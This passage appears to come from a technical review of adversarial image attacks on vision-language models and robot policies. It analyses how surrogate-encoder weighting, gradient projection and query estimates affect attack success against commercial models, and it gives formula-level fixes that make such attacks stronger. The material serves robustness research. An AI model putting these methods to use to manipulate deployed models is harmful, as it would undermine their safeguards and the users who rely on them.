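In practice, these weights hardly respond to the attack's progress on each encoder. Suppose the loss on one of three encoders falls steadily to a quarter of its starting value over 300 steps, while the other two losses stay constant. The falling loss has a ratio of about 0.995 at each step, so its encoder gets a weight of 0.997 and the others get 1.002. Random crops have a much larger effect. If a crop raises one encoder's loss from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, that encoder's weight jumps to 1.14 and the others' fall to 0.93. At T = 1, the weights are therefore nearly equal, with some noise.

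The ablation is consistent with dynamic weighting having a small effect. On 100 images, replacing the dynamic weights with equal ones lowered FOA-Attack's success rate from 81% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% on Claude 3.5. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### The same idea with the sign reversed

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack to create IAU-FOA. The new version uses five surrogates: the three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and InternVL3-1B (a small VLM). At each step, it makes five copies of the image with different brightness levels and shifted colours, and averages their gradients.

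IAU-FOA weights the surrogate encoders by the ratio of current to previous similarity, whereas FOA-Attack used the ratio of losses. Similarity rises as the loss falls, so IAU-FOA gives more weight to the encoder that has just improved most, which is the opposite of FOA-Attack's 2025 rule.

The 2026 paper compares four ways of setting the weights, with everything else unchanged. The test used 100 image pairs on each of six commercial models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5.

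| Weights | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77 | 85 | 82 | 80.0 |
| Random | 76 | 81 | 87 | 81.7 |
| Proportional to current similarity | 80 | 85 | 91 | 83.2 |
| IAU-FOA's dynamic weights | 81 | 85 | 92 | 85.5 |

Dynamic weights gain 5.5 points over equal weights, and random weights achieve almost a third of that gain. With 600 attempts per rule, gaps of about two points could easily be chance. The 5.5-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, but all six models saw the same 100 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 600 independent attempts would give.

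It is also unclear what the dynamic weights respond to. The ratio compares consecutive evaluations, and the five brightness copies count as separate evaluations, so the rule usually compares a darker copy of the image with a brighter one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the copies can change the ratio. An encoder could gain weight because it handles a brighter image well, even with no progress towards the target.

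In 2025, a rule that favours slow encoders did slightly better than equal weights. In 2026, a rule that favours fast encoders beat equal weights by a larger margin, as did weights proportional to similarity, which favour the encoders that already match the target best. The 2026 comparison leaves out the 2025 rule, so nobody has tested the two directions in the same attack. So far, the larger gains have come from rules that do the opposite of balancing. That may make sense for a transfer attack, because a surrogate that is hard to align may need changes to the image that don't work on other models.

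DGBA would also favour the encoders closest to the target here, because it divides each encoder's gradient by its loss, and their losses are smallest. An attacker could instead favour the encoders furthest from the target by dividing each similarity's gradient by the similarity, as long as all the similarities are positive. Jia and colleagues don't try this in either of their papers.

AdvDiffVLM also adapts how it combines the surrogates' gradients, but it uses an image generator instead of a pixel budget. The Common Weakness Attack looks for perturbations in regions where the surrogates' losses are flat, on the theory that these transfer better. Li and colleagues note that a version of it succeeded on 22% of images against Google's Bard. Neither attack's results isolate the effect of how the surrogates are weighted. SGHA-Attack weights its five target images by how well they fit the text,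 but its settings make the weights almost equal. A difference in cosine similarity of 0.05 changes the ratio of two weights by only 1%.

Weighting adds little to IAU-FOA compared with its other parts. Removing the brightness and colour changes lowers the mean success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the matching of image parts lowers it to 69.2%.

### Results on models from 2026

Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on 11 commercial models and re-ran several older attacks with the same five surrogates. The table gives success rates for some of these models, measured on 1,000 image pairs each, with a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. They did not run M-Attack or FOA-Attack on the three newest models.

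| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 52.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 72.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 55.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 66.9 | 75.6 |

AnyAttack succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of the six commercial models in the main comparison. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often than M-Attack on still newer models: 60% versus 40% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% versus 40% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and 97% versus 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

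M-Attack used to work better against OpenAI's models than Anthropic's, but newer results show the reverse. In the 2025 tests, it succeeded on 60.3% of images against GPT-4o and 6.0% against Claude 3.5. Its success rate is now 28.5% against GPT-5.5 and 53.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. The later tests used more surrogates, but that alone doesn't obviously explain why the attack became less effective against one company's models and more effective against the other's. The companies may have changed their vision encoders or the way they process images, but outsiders can't check this.

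FOA-Attack's lead also shrank in the re-runs. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it beat M-Attack by 70.7% to 52.6% in the 2025 paper, but by only 57.5% to 56.9% in the 2026 one. Part of the earlier lead came from a second attempt. FOA-Attack starts with three clusters and tries again with five if the attack fails, whereas M-Attack got one attempt. On 100 images against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 73%, while FOA-Attack succeeded on 76% with one attempt and 81% with two. Retrying also requires feedback from the closed model, which a pure transfer attack does not use.

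### Where these attacks fall short

Most of the high success rates depend on a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in the early attacks on CLIP and ALBEF. Wang and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels for their perturbed images at 16/255, or a typical change of nine brightness levels per pixel value. Changes of that size can be visible in smooth areas such as sky.

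Simple image processing also weakens the attacks. When Jia and colleagues passed the images through a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, IAU-FOA's mean success rate fell from 85.5% to 60.5%. JPEG compression only lowered it to 80.3%. The filter result applies to an attack that ignores the filter, and an attacker who expected it could include it in the optimisation.

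Targeted attacks often fail even when they don't have to transfer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open VLMs using each model's own vision encoder. At ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, untargeted attacks changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of cases on every model. Targeted attacks succeeded in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget didn't help on Phi-3.5-Vision, so the budget was probably not the obstacle there. The optimisation ran for only 50 steps and may have been too weak.

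In all of these tests, a closed model is asked to describe an image. To make it answer a request it would normally refuse, the attacker has to change the language model's behaviour as well as what it receives from the vision encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that images optimised to override refusals on one or more open VLMs almost never worked on other VLMs, except very similar ones.

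## When multi-task methods apply to a multi-modal model

Gradient balancing and conflict removal both need several gradients with respect to the same variables. An attack on a multi-modal model produces such gradients when it optimizes one perturbation for several goals, regardless of how many input types the model accepts.

### Several losses on one perturbation

When a single image perturbation δ has to serve m losses, the attacker's problem is:

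maximise w₁L₁(x + δ) + … + wₘLₘ(x + δ) over δ, with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k

All the gradients have the same shape, as in an attack on a multi-task model, so the attacker can add them, compare their lengths and measure the angles between them. The losses may come from several questions about one photograph, several surrogate encoders or several target embeddings.

The earlier three-pixel example, with gradients (4, −2, 1) and (−0.3, 0.2, 0.4), applies unchanged if tasks A and B are two questions about the same image.

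A model that computes one output in stages can also give several losses. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π0, a VLA that turns random noise into a series of robot movements in ten denoising steps. At each step, the network predicts how to change its current draft of the movements. The attack covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image with a patch optimised to change these predictions as much as possible. Each step therefore has its own loss, and all ten losses depend on the same patch.

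Attacking only the first step broke 99.8% of the simulated tasks that π0 could otherwise complete. Attacking the summed losses of the first three steps broke 77.5%, and attacking those of the first five broke 79.7%. Tae and Lee attribute the lower rates to gradient conflict, because the gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35.

That conflict can't explain the drop from one step to three. Tae and Lee also report that the first step's gradient agrees well with those of its immediate neighbours, which are the only other steps the three-step attack uses. The results were also unstable. On one of the four sets of tasks, the three-step attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across three runs. Attacking any one of the first six steps alone broke nearly every task, so the summed loss may be harder to optimise.

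### One loss on separate perturbations

*When Alignment Fails* (2025) considers attackers who change both a robot's camera image v and its written instruction t:

minimise L(M(v + δᵥ, t + δₜ), A) over δᵥ and δₜ

M is the robot policy, and L is an attack loss that compares the policy's output with an action A. There is only one loss, so the attacker has no tasks to balance.

The attacker gets two gradients, but, as with MMAS, they have different shapes, so they have no inner product and therefore no conflict to remove. Padding both gradients with zeros to fit them into one long list doesn't help. Each would have zeros wherever the other has entries, so their inner product would always be zero and PCGrad would never change either of them.

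Weighting the gradients has no effect either if the attacker uses sign steps, since sign(w · ∇ᵥL) is the same for every positive w. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss and could also shift the text's embedding continuously, within a cap εₜ. To first order, the largest possible rise would be

εᵥ‖∇ᵥL‖₁ + εₜ‖∇ₜL‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Each perturbation has its own term and budget, so the attacker can maximise the two terms separately.

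This approximation leaves out how one change alters the effect of the other. Suppose the attacker can shift an image by an amount u between −1 and 1 and can also swap one word. Let s be 1 if the attacker swaps the word and 0 otherwise, and suppose the loss changes by 2u + 1.5s − 5us.

| Attack | Image shift u | Word swapped | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 1 | no | +2 |
| Word only | 0 | yes | +1.5 |
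| Both, independently | 1 | yes | −1.5 |
| Word first, then image | −1 | yes | +4.5 |
| Image first, then word | 1 | no | +2 |

Each change raises the loss on its own, but the two cancel when combined. If the attacker swaps the word first, the image gradient changes from +2 to −3, so the attacker shifts the image in the opposite direction. If the attacker shifts the image first, swapping the word would lower the loss, so the attack stops at +2.

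The general formula gives no reason to start with the text, so the best order has to be found by experiment. Co-Attack changes the text first, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that order better when it swapped the two stages of its own attack, SimVLA. The paper suggests that the changed text gives the image attack a better target, and that text changes add more to transfer than image changes do. CoGA, however, worked best on entailment when it changed the image first. *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (2024) also perturbs the image first, then replaces words, starting with those the model attends to most.

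The attacker must also set separate budgets and step sizes for the image and the text. For the image, these are the maximum change to each pixel value, the step size and the number of steps. For the text, they are the number of words to replace and the number of substitutes to try for each. Word replacements and pixel changes have no common unit, so researchers usually fix both budgets and then vary one at a time. *On Success and Simplicity* normally allows one replaced word and a change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. With half that image budget, SimVLA's perturbations still transferred better from ALBEF to a CLIP model than perturbations from a rival attack, DRA, with the full budget.

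### Several losses and separate perturbations

When an attacker uses several losses and two perturbations, each loss has a gradient for each perturbation. Gradients for the same perturbation can conflict, or one can dominate the others, but the angle between gradients for different perturbations is still undefined.

*Band Together* (2026) studies this case in recommender systems that use products' pictures and descriptions. The attacker wants the system to recommend one product to many users, and perturbs the embeddings of the product's picture and description, each within its own budget. Some users' recommendations depend more on pictures and others' more on text, so different groups of users contribute most to the picture and text gradients. *Band Together* calls this "cross-modal gradient mismatch". This mismatch doesn't require an angle between the two gradients.

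Suppose an attacker can change one picture value and one text value. Raising the picture value by one unit raises user A's score by 5 and lowers user B's by 4. Raising the text value by one unit lowers A's score by 4 and raises B's by 5. The summed gradient is +1 for each value, so the attacker raises both. If both budgets are 1, using them in full raises each user's score by 1. If the picture budget is 2 and the text budget is still 1, it raises A's score by 6 and lowers B's by 3.

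Reweighting the users can't resolve this conflict if the attacker takes full-sized sign steps, because all four combinations of up and down lower at least one user's score. Although the conflict arises within each modality, the attacker has to resolve it through the budgets, by keeping the picture step between 0.8 and 1.25 times the text step.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) compares gradients only on the image side. Its DeBias-Attack changes the text separately and computes two image gradients, one for the original image and one for a reference image with little meaningful content. It then reduces the part of the original image's gradient that agrees with the reference gradient, whereas PCGrad removes the part that opposes another gradient. The idea is that if a direction works even on a nearly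 meaningless image, it probably exploits a quirk of the surrogate model and is unlikely to transfer.

### Dividing by the loss in a targeted attack

DGBA divides each gradient by its loss so that the same percentage rise counts equally for every task. A targeted attack has to lower the losses instead, and these weights then favour the goals it has almost reached. A goal with a loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, while one with a loss of 2.0 gets 0.5. With these weights, the attack minimises the sum of log Lᵢ, which has no lower limit as any one loss approaches zero. The attack can therefore keep lowering the sum by reducing one loss while the other stays high.

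How much this matters depends on the type of loss. Cross-entropy loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability of the target label, and its gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p. That size is 0.049 at a loss of 0.05 and 0.865 at a loss of 2.0, so equal weights already favour the unfinished goal by about 18 to 1. DGBA's weights change the sizes to 0.98 and 0.43, which favours the nearly finished goal by more than 2 to 1.

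Favouring such goals may be acceptable when they are surrogates, but it is a poor choice when every goal matters, for example when one image has to make the model give chosen answers to ten questions.

### Losses below zero

A negative loss causes a worse problem. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) attacks question answering by lowering the cosine similarity between two embeddings, one for the image and question together and one for the answer. An attacker who writes this as a loss to raise gets L = −cos, which is negative whenever the similarity is positive. At a similarity of 0.8, DGBA would follow

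∇L / L = (−∇cos) / (−0.8) = ∇cos / 0.8

which makes the embeddings *more* similar. A targeted attack that minimises −cos suffers the same reversal, and moves the image away from its target.

Dividing by |L| instead would correct the direction, but the weight would become huge when the similarity is near zero. A similarity of 0.01, for example, would give a weight of 100.

A better fix is to use 1 − cos, which has the same gradient as −cos but is never negative. It also gives sensible weights in an untargeted attack. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 gets a weight of 5 and a pair with a similarity of 0 gets a weight of 1, so the attack concentrates on pairs that are still similar.

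In a targeted attack, dividing by 1 − cos would still favour the goals closest to completion. The attacker could instead use weights that grow with the remaining loss:

wᵢ = Lᵢ / (L₁ + … + Lₘ)

Losses of 0.05 and 2.0 then get weights of 0.024 and 0.976, and the attack moves in the same direction as one that minimises the sum of the squared losses. If the losses have different units, the attacker should first divide each loss by its starting value. A goal that the attack cannot reach would still get most of the weight, as it can in min-max weighting.

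An attacker can also apply DGBA to a positive quantity they want to raise, such as the probability p of a chosen answer. Since ∇p / p is the gradient of log p, DGBA then becomes the plain sum of the cross-entropy gradients. All of these repairs follow from the formulas and are not published results.

### When the model gives no gradients

Closed models don't give attackers the gradients that these methods need. Surrogates do, with the drawbacks described earlier.

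The alternative is to estimate the gradient from queries. The attacker picks q random directions uₖ, moves the image a small distance h both ways along each one, and computes

ĝ = (1/q) Σₖ [L(x + huₖ) − L(x − huₖ)] / (2h) · uₖ

This takes 2q queries per step for one goal. If the attacker has m goals, each a different question about the image, every altered image needs m queries, and the total is 2qm per step. With q = 50 directions and 100 steps, one question takes 10,000 queries and ten questions take 100,000. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) uses surrogate models because query-based attacks need so many queries.

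Attacking several questions at once takes the same extra queries whether the attacker balances the gradients or simply sums them, because both methods need an answer to every question. A multi-task vision model avoids these extra queries because one query returns the depth, surface normals and segmentation together. Closed chat models return text, so the attacker also needs a loss that responds to tiny changes in the image even when the wording of the answer stays the same.

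The estimates are also noisy. For an image with 150,000 pixel values and 50 random directions, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true one. If the attacker uses different directions for each goal, the estimates will be almost perpendicular even when the true gradients conflict. Using the same directions for every goal roughly preserves the angle between the true gradients, with a typical error of about 0.14 in the cosine.

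### What to measure before choosing a method

Anyone who can compute the gradients can check for dominance and conflict on a few images before choosing a method. The table shows three measures for the three-pixel example.

| Measure | Formula | Value | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | ‖g_A‖ / ‖g_B‖ | 8.5 | Far from 1: one gradient may dominate, so balancing may help |
| Cosine similarity | g_A · g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖) | −0.49 | Clearly negative: the gradients conflict, so projection has something to remove |
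| Survival ratio | ‖g_A + g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ + ‖g_B‖) | 0.85 | Near 1: little cancels; near 0: almost everything cancels |

Tae and Lee use the survival ratio, which measures how much of the gradients' combined length remains after adding them. The ratio can mislead when one gradient is much longer than the other. In the example it is 0.85 because task A's gradient accounts for most of the length, yet a sign step along the sum makes the model slightly better at task B. If the attacker first scales both gradients to length 1, the ratio drops to 0.51.

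The survival ratio can also fall without any conflict. For m perpendicular gradients of equal length, the ratio is 1/√m, or 0.32 for ten gradients, and it is higher if their lengths differ. Tae and Lee measured 0.45 for their ten denoising steps, which alone is not evidence of conflict because perpendicular gradients of unequal length could give the same ratio.

For sign steps, the sum of absolute values is a better measure of length. To first order, the survival ratio is then the total rise in loss from one shared perturbation divided by the total rise if each goal had its own perturbation. In the example, this is 6.9/7.9, or 87%.

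A cosine similarity near zero between two goals' gradients is hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients of a single objective for two crops of the same image, and the similarity fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. Two goals that fully agree could therefore appear to have perpendicular gradients if the attacker measured each one on a different crop. It is safer to use the same crop for both goals and, as a baseline, to check how much one goal's gradient varies between measurements.

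### Two studies of training

Two studies from 2026 measured gradient conflict while training unified vision-language models, which use the same parameters for several tasks. In both, the tasks were answering questions about images and generating images. As with BalGrad, the gradients were taken with respect to the model's parameters, so the findings apply only indirectly to attacks.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, trained the open model Janus-Pro on pairs of responses so that it would favour the better one in each pair. In 200 measurements on the 7-billion-parameter version, the gradients for image generation and question answering had an average cosine similarity of −0.0001, and the image generation gradient was about 14 times as long. They attribute the difference in length mainly to the number of tokens, since a generated image has 576 and a text answer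 has 30 to 100, and the training objective sums a term for each token.

PCGrad has almost nothing to remove when gradients are this close to perpendicular. It raised the question-answering score by 0.02, from a baseline of 2.49. Three balancing methods raised it by 0.01 to 0.04, and these gains were not statistically significant. Training on question answering alone raised it by 0.26. PCGrad's gain is within the range for the balancing methods, although Rao and Rachuri say that those methods kept the score above the baseline and PCGrad did not.

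None of the methods significantly improved image generation, even when Rao and Rachuri trained on that task alone. The loss stayed close to what random guessing about the better image in each pair would produce. The longer gradient therefore carried little useful information, and its length didn't show how much the model could learn from it.

Token counts could cause a similar imbalance in attacks. Suppose an attacker perturbs one image to make the model answer one question with a single word and another with a long sentence. If the attacker sums the loss over tokens, the sentence will tend to have the larger gradient. Averaging the loss over tokens would reduce this difference.

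In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether less gradient conflict during training leads to a better model. They trained small networks to draw coloured 5-by-5 grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. Across 63 runs, they varied the data mix, the random seed and the method for combining gradients. Conflict about a quarter of the way through training hardly predicted final accuracy averaged over the two tasks (rank correlation −0.198, 95% confidence interval −0.463 to 0.079).

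The result is less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives 0.145 as the strongest such correlation for any measure of conflict, but the paper's main chart shows a stronger one of −0.198. In a separate analysis by layer, one layer reached −0.36, with an interval that excludes zero. The study could reliably detect only correlations with a magnitude of about 0.36 or more, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

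Jiang and colleagues also removed the conflict by projecting one task's gradient. Removing all of it lowered average accuracy by 0.002, compared with a spread of 0.037 between random seeds. But their measure of conflict, which is on the same scale as cosine similarity, was only 0.005 before the projection, so the experiment can't show what happens when strongly conflicting gradients are corrected.

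The length ratio correlated more strongly with average accuracy, at −0.65, but mostly because of the runs that had failed to learn generation. Among the runs that succeeded, the correlation was 0.02. Training loss was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.93 at the end of training.

Trying a method on one image takes far less compute than training a model, so attackers have less need to predict the outcome from conflict or length ratios. They can run the plain sum and the alternatives on a small sample and compare the final losses for each goal. Attacking each goal alone would also show how much damage they give up by using one perturbation for all the goals.

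## Removing conflicting gradients: two tests on multi-modal models

In Bui and colleagues' attacks on four classifiers, PCGrad did no better than equal weights, but the gradients hardly conflicted. Two experiments from 2026 test conflict removal on multi-modal models where the gradients do conflict. One pulls an image towards a sentence and a picture at once. The other optimises a patch in a robot's camera view to disturb several stages of one computation.

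### A sentence and a picture as targets

When a transfer attack turns its target sentence into a picture, the image generator adds details that the sentence doesn't specify. If the sentence mentions a dog, the picture also shows a particular breed and background, and the attack copies those too. To correct for this, the TGGR method in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence itself as a second target.

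Let e be the embedding of the perturbed image, p that of the generated picture and s that of the sentence. The attack minimises two losses, −cos(e, p) and −cos(e, s), whose gradients with respect to the pixels are g_P and g_S. Although one target is text, both gradients have the shape of the image, so the attacker can compare and combine them. If their inner product is negative, TGGR uses PCGrad's projection to remove the part of g_P that opposes g_S, which leaves g_P′. Otherwise g_P′ is simply g_P. PCGrad would also correct g_S against g_P. TGGR does not, because the attacker wants the model to produce the sentence and uses the picture only as a means. The combined gradient is

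g = 0.7 g_P′ + 0.3 g_S

The inner product of g and g_S is never negative, so a small step against g cannot worsen the match with the sentence. TGGR then takes the sign of g, which removes that guarantee.

To see how often the gradients conflict, Huang and colleagues attacked 200 images with the plain weighted sum, 0.7 g_P + 0.3 g_S, and measured the cosine similarity between g_P and g_S during the attacks.

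| Step | Images with a negative cosine | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.267 |
| 150 | 76.5% | −0.148 |
| 299 | 83.5% | −0.204 |

TGGR builds on M-Attack, which takes a new random crop at every step. Crop noise can't explain these values, because Zhao and colleagues found that gradients for different crops are almost perpendicular, so the noise would push the mean towards zero.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the early steps create broad features that both targets share, and that later steps refine textures and other details the sentence doesn't mention. They call the conflict direct evidence that irrelevant visual details harm the attack. The geometry of the embeddings offers a less dramatic explanation. If all three embeddings have length 1, the directions that bring e closer to p and to s have the inner product

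p · s − (e · p)(e · s)

Suppose the picture and the sentence have a similarity of 0.30. Early in the attack, e might have a similarity of 0.40 with the picture and 0.15 with the sentence, which gives 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, so the directions agree. Later the similarities might be 0.85 and 0.40, which gives 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04, so the directions conflict. If the similarities are positive, this can happen only when the perturbed image already matches the sentence better than the target picture does. Moving the image closer to the picture then makes it match the sentence less well, because the picture is an imperfect match for the sentence, whatever details it contains. The pixel gradients also pass through the encoder, which can change the angle between them, so this mechanism is plausible but not proven.

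### What the projection changes

As with PCGrad for two tasks, the projection amounts to a choice of weights. When the gradients conflict, TGGR's combined gradient equals

0.7 g_P + (0.3 + 0.7c) g_S, where c = −(g_P · g_S) / ‖g_S‖²

Huang and colleagues don't report the gradients' lengths. If the lengths are equal and the cosine is −0.204, the average at the last measured step, the sentence's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.44. A plain sum with weights of 0.61 and 0.39 would point in the same direction.

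Under the same assumptions, the plain sum already improves the match with both targets for a typical image. It would worsen the match with the sentence only if the cosine fell below −0.43. For steps of equal length, the projection improves the match with the sentence about 1.8 times as fast as the plain sum does, and the match with the picture about 10% more slowly.

### Ten points from adding, four from projecting

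Huang and colleagues tested the parts of TGGR on GPT-4o. They used the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Each photograph's target sentence was a caption chosen at random from MSCOCO. GPT-4o described the perturbed image, and an attack succeeded if a GPT-4o judge scored the similarity between the description and the target sentence above 0.3. The CLIP score is the average of the same similarity measured with five CLIP text encoders.

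| Gradient used | ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only (M-Attack) | 82% | 56.67 |
| Sentence only | 74% | 55.39 |
| Plain weighted sum | 92% | 58.95 |
| Weighted sum after projection (TGGR) | 96% | 61.01 |

The sentence alone worked surprisingly well, given how poorly AttackVLM's text matching transfers. In the same paper, AttackVLM succeeded on at most 6% of images against GPT-4o with any single surrogate. M-Attack's crops and its combination of three surrogates evidently matter more than whether the target is a sentence or a picture.

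Adding the second target accounts for ten of the 14 points that TGGR gains over M-Attack in success rate, and removing the conflict by projection accounts for the other four. The projection contributes a larger share of the gain in CLIP score, 2.06 of 4.34. The CLIP score reflects small improvements in every description, whereas the success rate changes only when a description crosses the threshold. The CLIP score also rose by a similar amount for all five text encoders, including three that don't belong to the surrogates. But Huang and colleagues don't report how much either score varies between images or runs.

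The success rates probably come from 50 images, although the paper mentions only the 200 photographs and clearly used all of them to measure conflict. It reports 30 success rates, for several attacks and models, and every one is an even number. A sample of 50 can only produce even percentages, whereas about half the rates from 200 images should be odd after rounding to whole numbers. The chance of getting 30 even rates from 200 images is roughly one in a billion. If the sample was 50, the four-point difference on GPT-4o is two images, with TGGR succeeding on 48 and the plain sum on 46. If it was 200, the difference is eight images.

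The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for the gains, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates as if each attack had its own independent sample.

| Comparison on GPT-4o | Gain | With 200 images | With 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum over picture only | 10 | 3.4 to 16.6 | −3.6 to 23.7 |
| TGGR over plain sum | 4 | −0.8 to 9.0 | −6.6 to 15.2 |
| TGGR over picture only | 14 | 8.0 to 20.2 | 1.5 to 27.1 |

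In both cases, the projection's gain could be due to chance. With 50 images, the gain from adding the second target could be too, and only the full 14-point gain is unlikely to be.

Both attacks used the same photographs, so a paired comparison, which counts only the images where exactly one attack succeeded, would be fairer to TGGR. With 200 images, the projection might have gained eight successes and lost none. If the two attacks were equally good, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. If the projection gained 12 and lost four, the probability would be about 8%. Huang and colleagues don't publish results for individual images, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. With 50 images, the best case for the projection is two successes gained and none lost, and equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven half the time.

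Repeat runs could settle the matter, but Huang and colleagues report none. They set the random seed to 0 in every experiment, which fixes the crops but doesn't show how much other crops would change the result. The seed also doesn't fix the commercial models' outputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a GPT-4 judge gives varying results even with a fixed seed, and TGGR uses GPT-4o for both the description and the score.

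*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also tested both attacks against GPT-5, where M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images and FOA-Attack on 92%. The 95% intervals, which are consistent with a sample of 100 images, are 90.2% to 98.4% for M-Attack and 85.0% to 95.9% for FOA-Attack, so they mostly overlap.

The low threshold also makes small differences harder to see, since an attack that already succeeds 92% of the time has little room to improve. In that study, another attack, VISTA-Victim, succeeded against GPT-5 97% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, but only 69% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.7. Comparing TGGR with the plain sum at 0.5 or 0.7 would be more informative than at 0.3.

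TGGR's lead over M-Attack was smaller on the other three models than on GPT-4o, at two points on BLIP-2 and six on both LLaVA-13B and Gemini 2.0. Huang and colleagues report the plain sum's success rate only for GPT-4o, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the projection. The plain sum might account for the whole gain on the other models.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of removing conflicts from the effect of reweighting. Huang and colleagues chose the plain sum's weight of 0.7 by testing values on BLIP-2 and comparing CLIP scores. The best fixed weight on GPT-4o may be lower, and TGGR in effect lowers the weight late in the attack. The right baseline would be a plain sum whose weight fell from 0.7 to about 0.6 during the attack.

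They also didn't compare TGGR with FOA-Attack, which had beaten M-Attack in the FOA-Attack paper. Weak comparisons are a wider problem in this literature. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) re-ran many transfer attacks and found that several gradient-based ones don't outperform an older attack, VMI-FGSM. It links this to unfair comparisons.

### Ten denoising steps and one patch

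Tae and Lee tried PCGrad itself, in a white-box attack on the robot policy π0. In each of its ten denoising steps, π0 outputs a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the draft of the movements should change. For step k, the loss is the squared difference between the velocities with and without the patch:

Lₖ(δ) = ‖vₖ(patched image) − vₖ(clean image)‖²

The attacker raises the average of this loss over 696 frames from the robot's wrist camera, all taken from one of the four task sets in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The 32-by-32-pixel patch sits over the gripper and works on the other three task sets without changes.

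The patch remains in view during all ten denoising steps, whichever losses the attacker uses. "Attacking the first step" means that the attacker optimises the patch using only L₀. Tae and Lee call this version DRIFT, and it made π0 fail nearly every task it could otherwise complete. In all five recorded episodes with the patch, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, compared with about the 46th step without it. The arm still moved during the attack, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

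Tae and Lee attribute the weaker results of attacking several steps to gradients cancelling each other. They measure this cancellation with the survival ratio R, the share of the gradients' combined length that remains after adding them. In a supplementary experiment, they replace the plain sum with PCGrad for the first three, five and ten steps.

| Steps attacked | R, plain sum | R, PCGrad | ASR, plain sum | ASR, PCGrad |
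|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 77 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 14.9 | 30.9 |

The increase in R from 0.45 to 0.74 is good evidence that the ten gradients conflicted, because if they had been perpendicular, PCGrad would have left them unchanged and R would have stayed the same.

With three steps, there was little conflict to remove, since the sum of the gradients kept 94% of their combined length. A shorter sum also doesn't produce a smaller step, because the attack uses the sign of the gradient. Every pixel value in the patch moves by 0.01 whether R is 0.45 or 1, unless it has reached the end of its range. Conflict can hurt this attack only by making the step's direction worse, and R doesn't show whether that happened because it measures length.

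Small changes in a patch may still have large effects on the success rate. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel value in the patch could move from its starting value, DRIFT broke at most 8.2% of tasks with a limit of 0.05 and 97% with a limit of 0.1. Near such a threshold, a slightly better direction or a lucky random seed could turn a patch that often fails into one that nearly always works.

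### Two sets of baselines

The main paper and the supplement report different success rates for the plain sum. From three steps to five, the rate rises from 77.5% to 79.7% in the main paper but falls from 92% to 77% in the supplement. R also falls from three steps to five, so only the supplement's rates change in the same direction as R.

Tae and Lee don't explain the discrepancy. Their main results average three seeds on each of four sets of tasks, but they don't say how many seeds or sets the results in the supplement cover. For the three-step attack, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 8.7 to 27.7 points, depending on the set. If the supplementary results come from a single run or a single set of tasks, a difference of 14.5 points would be unremarkable.

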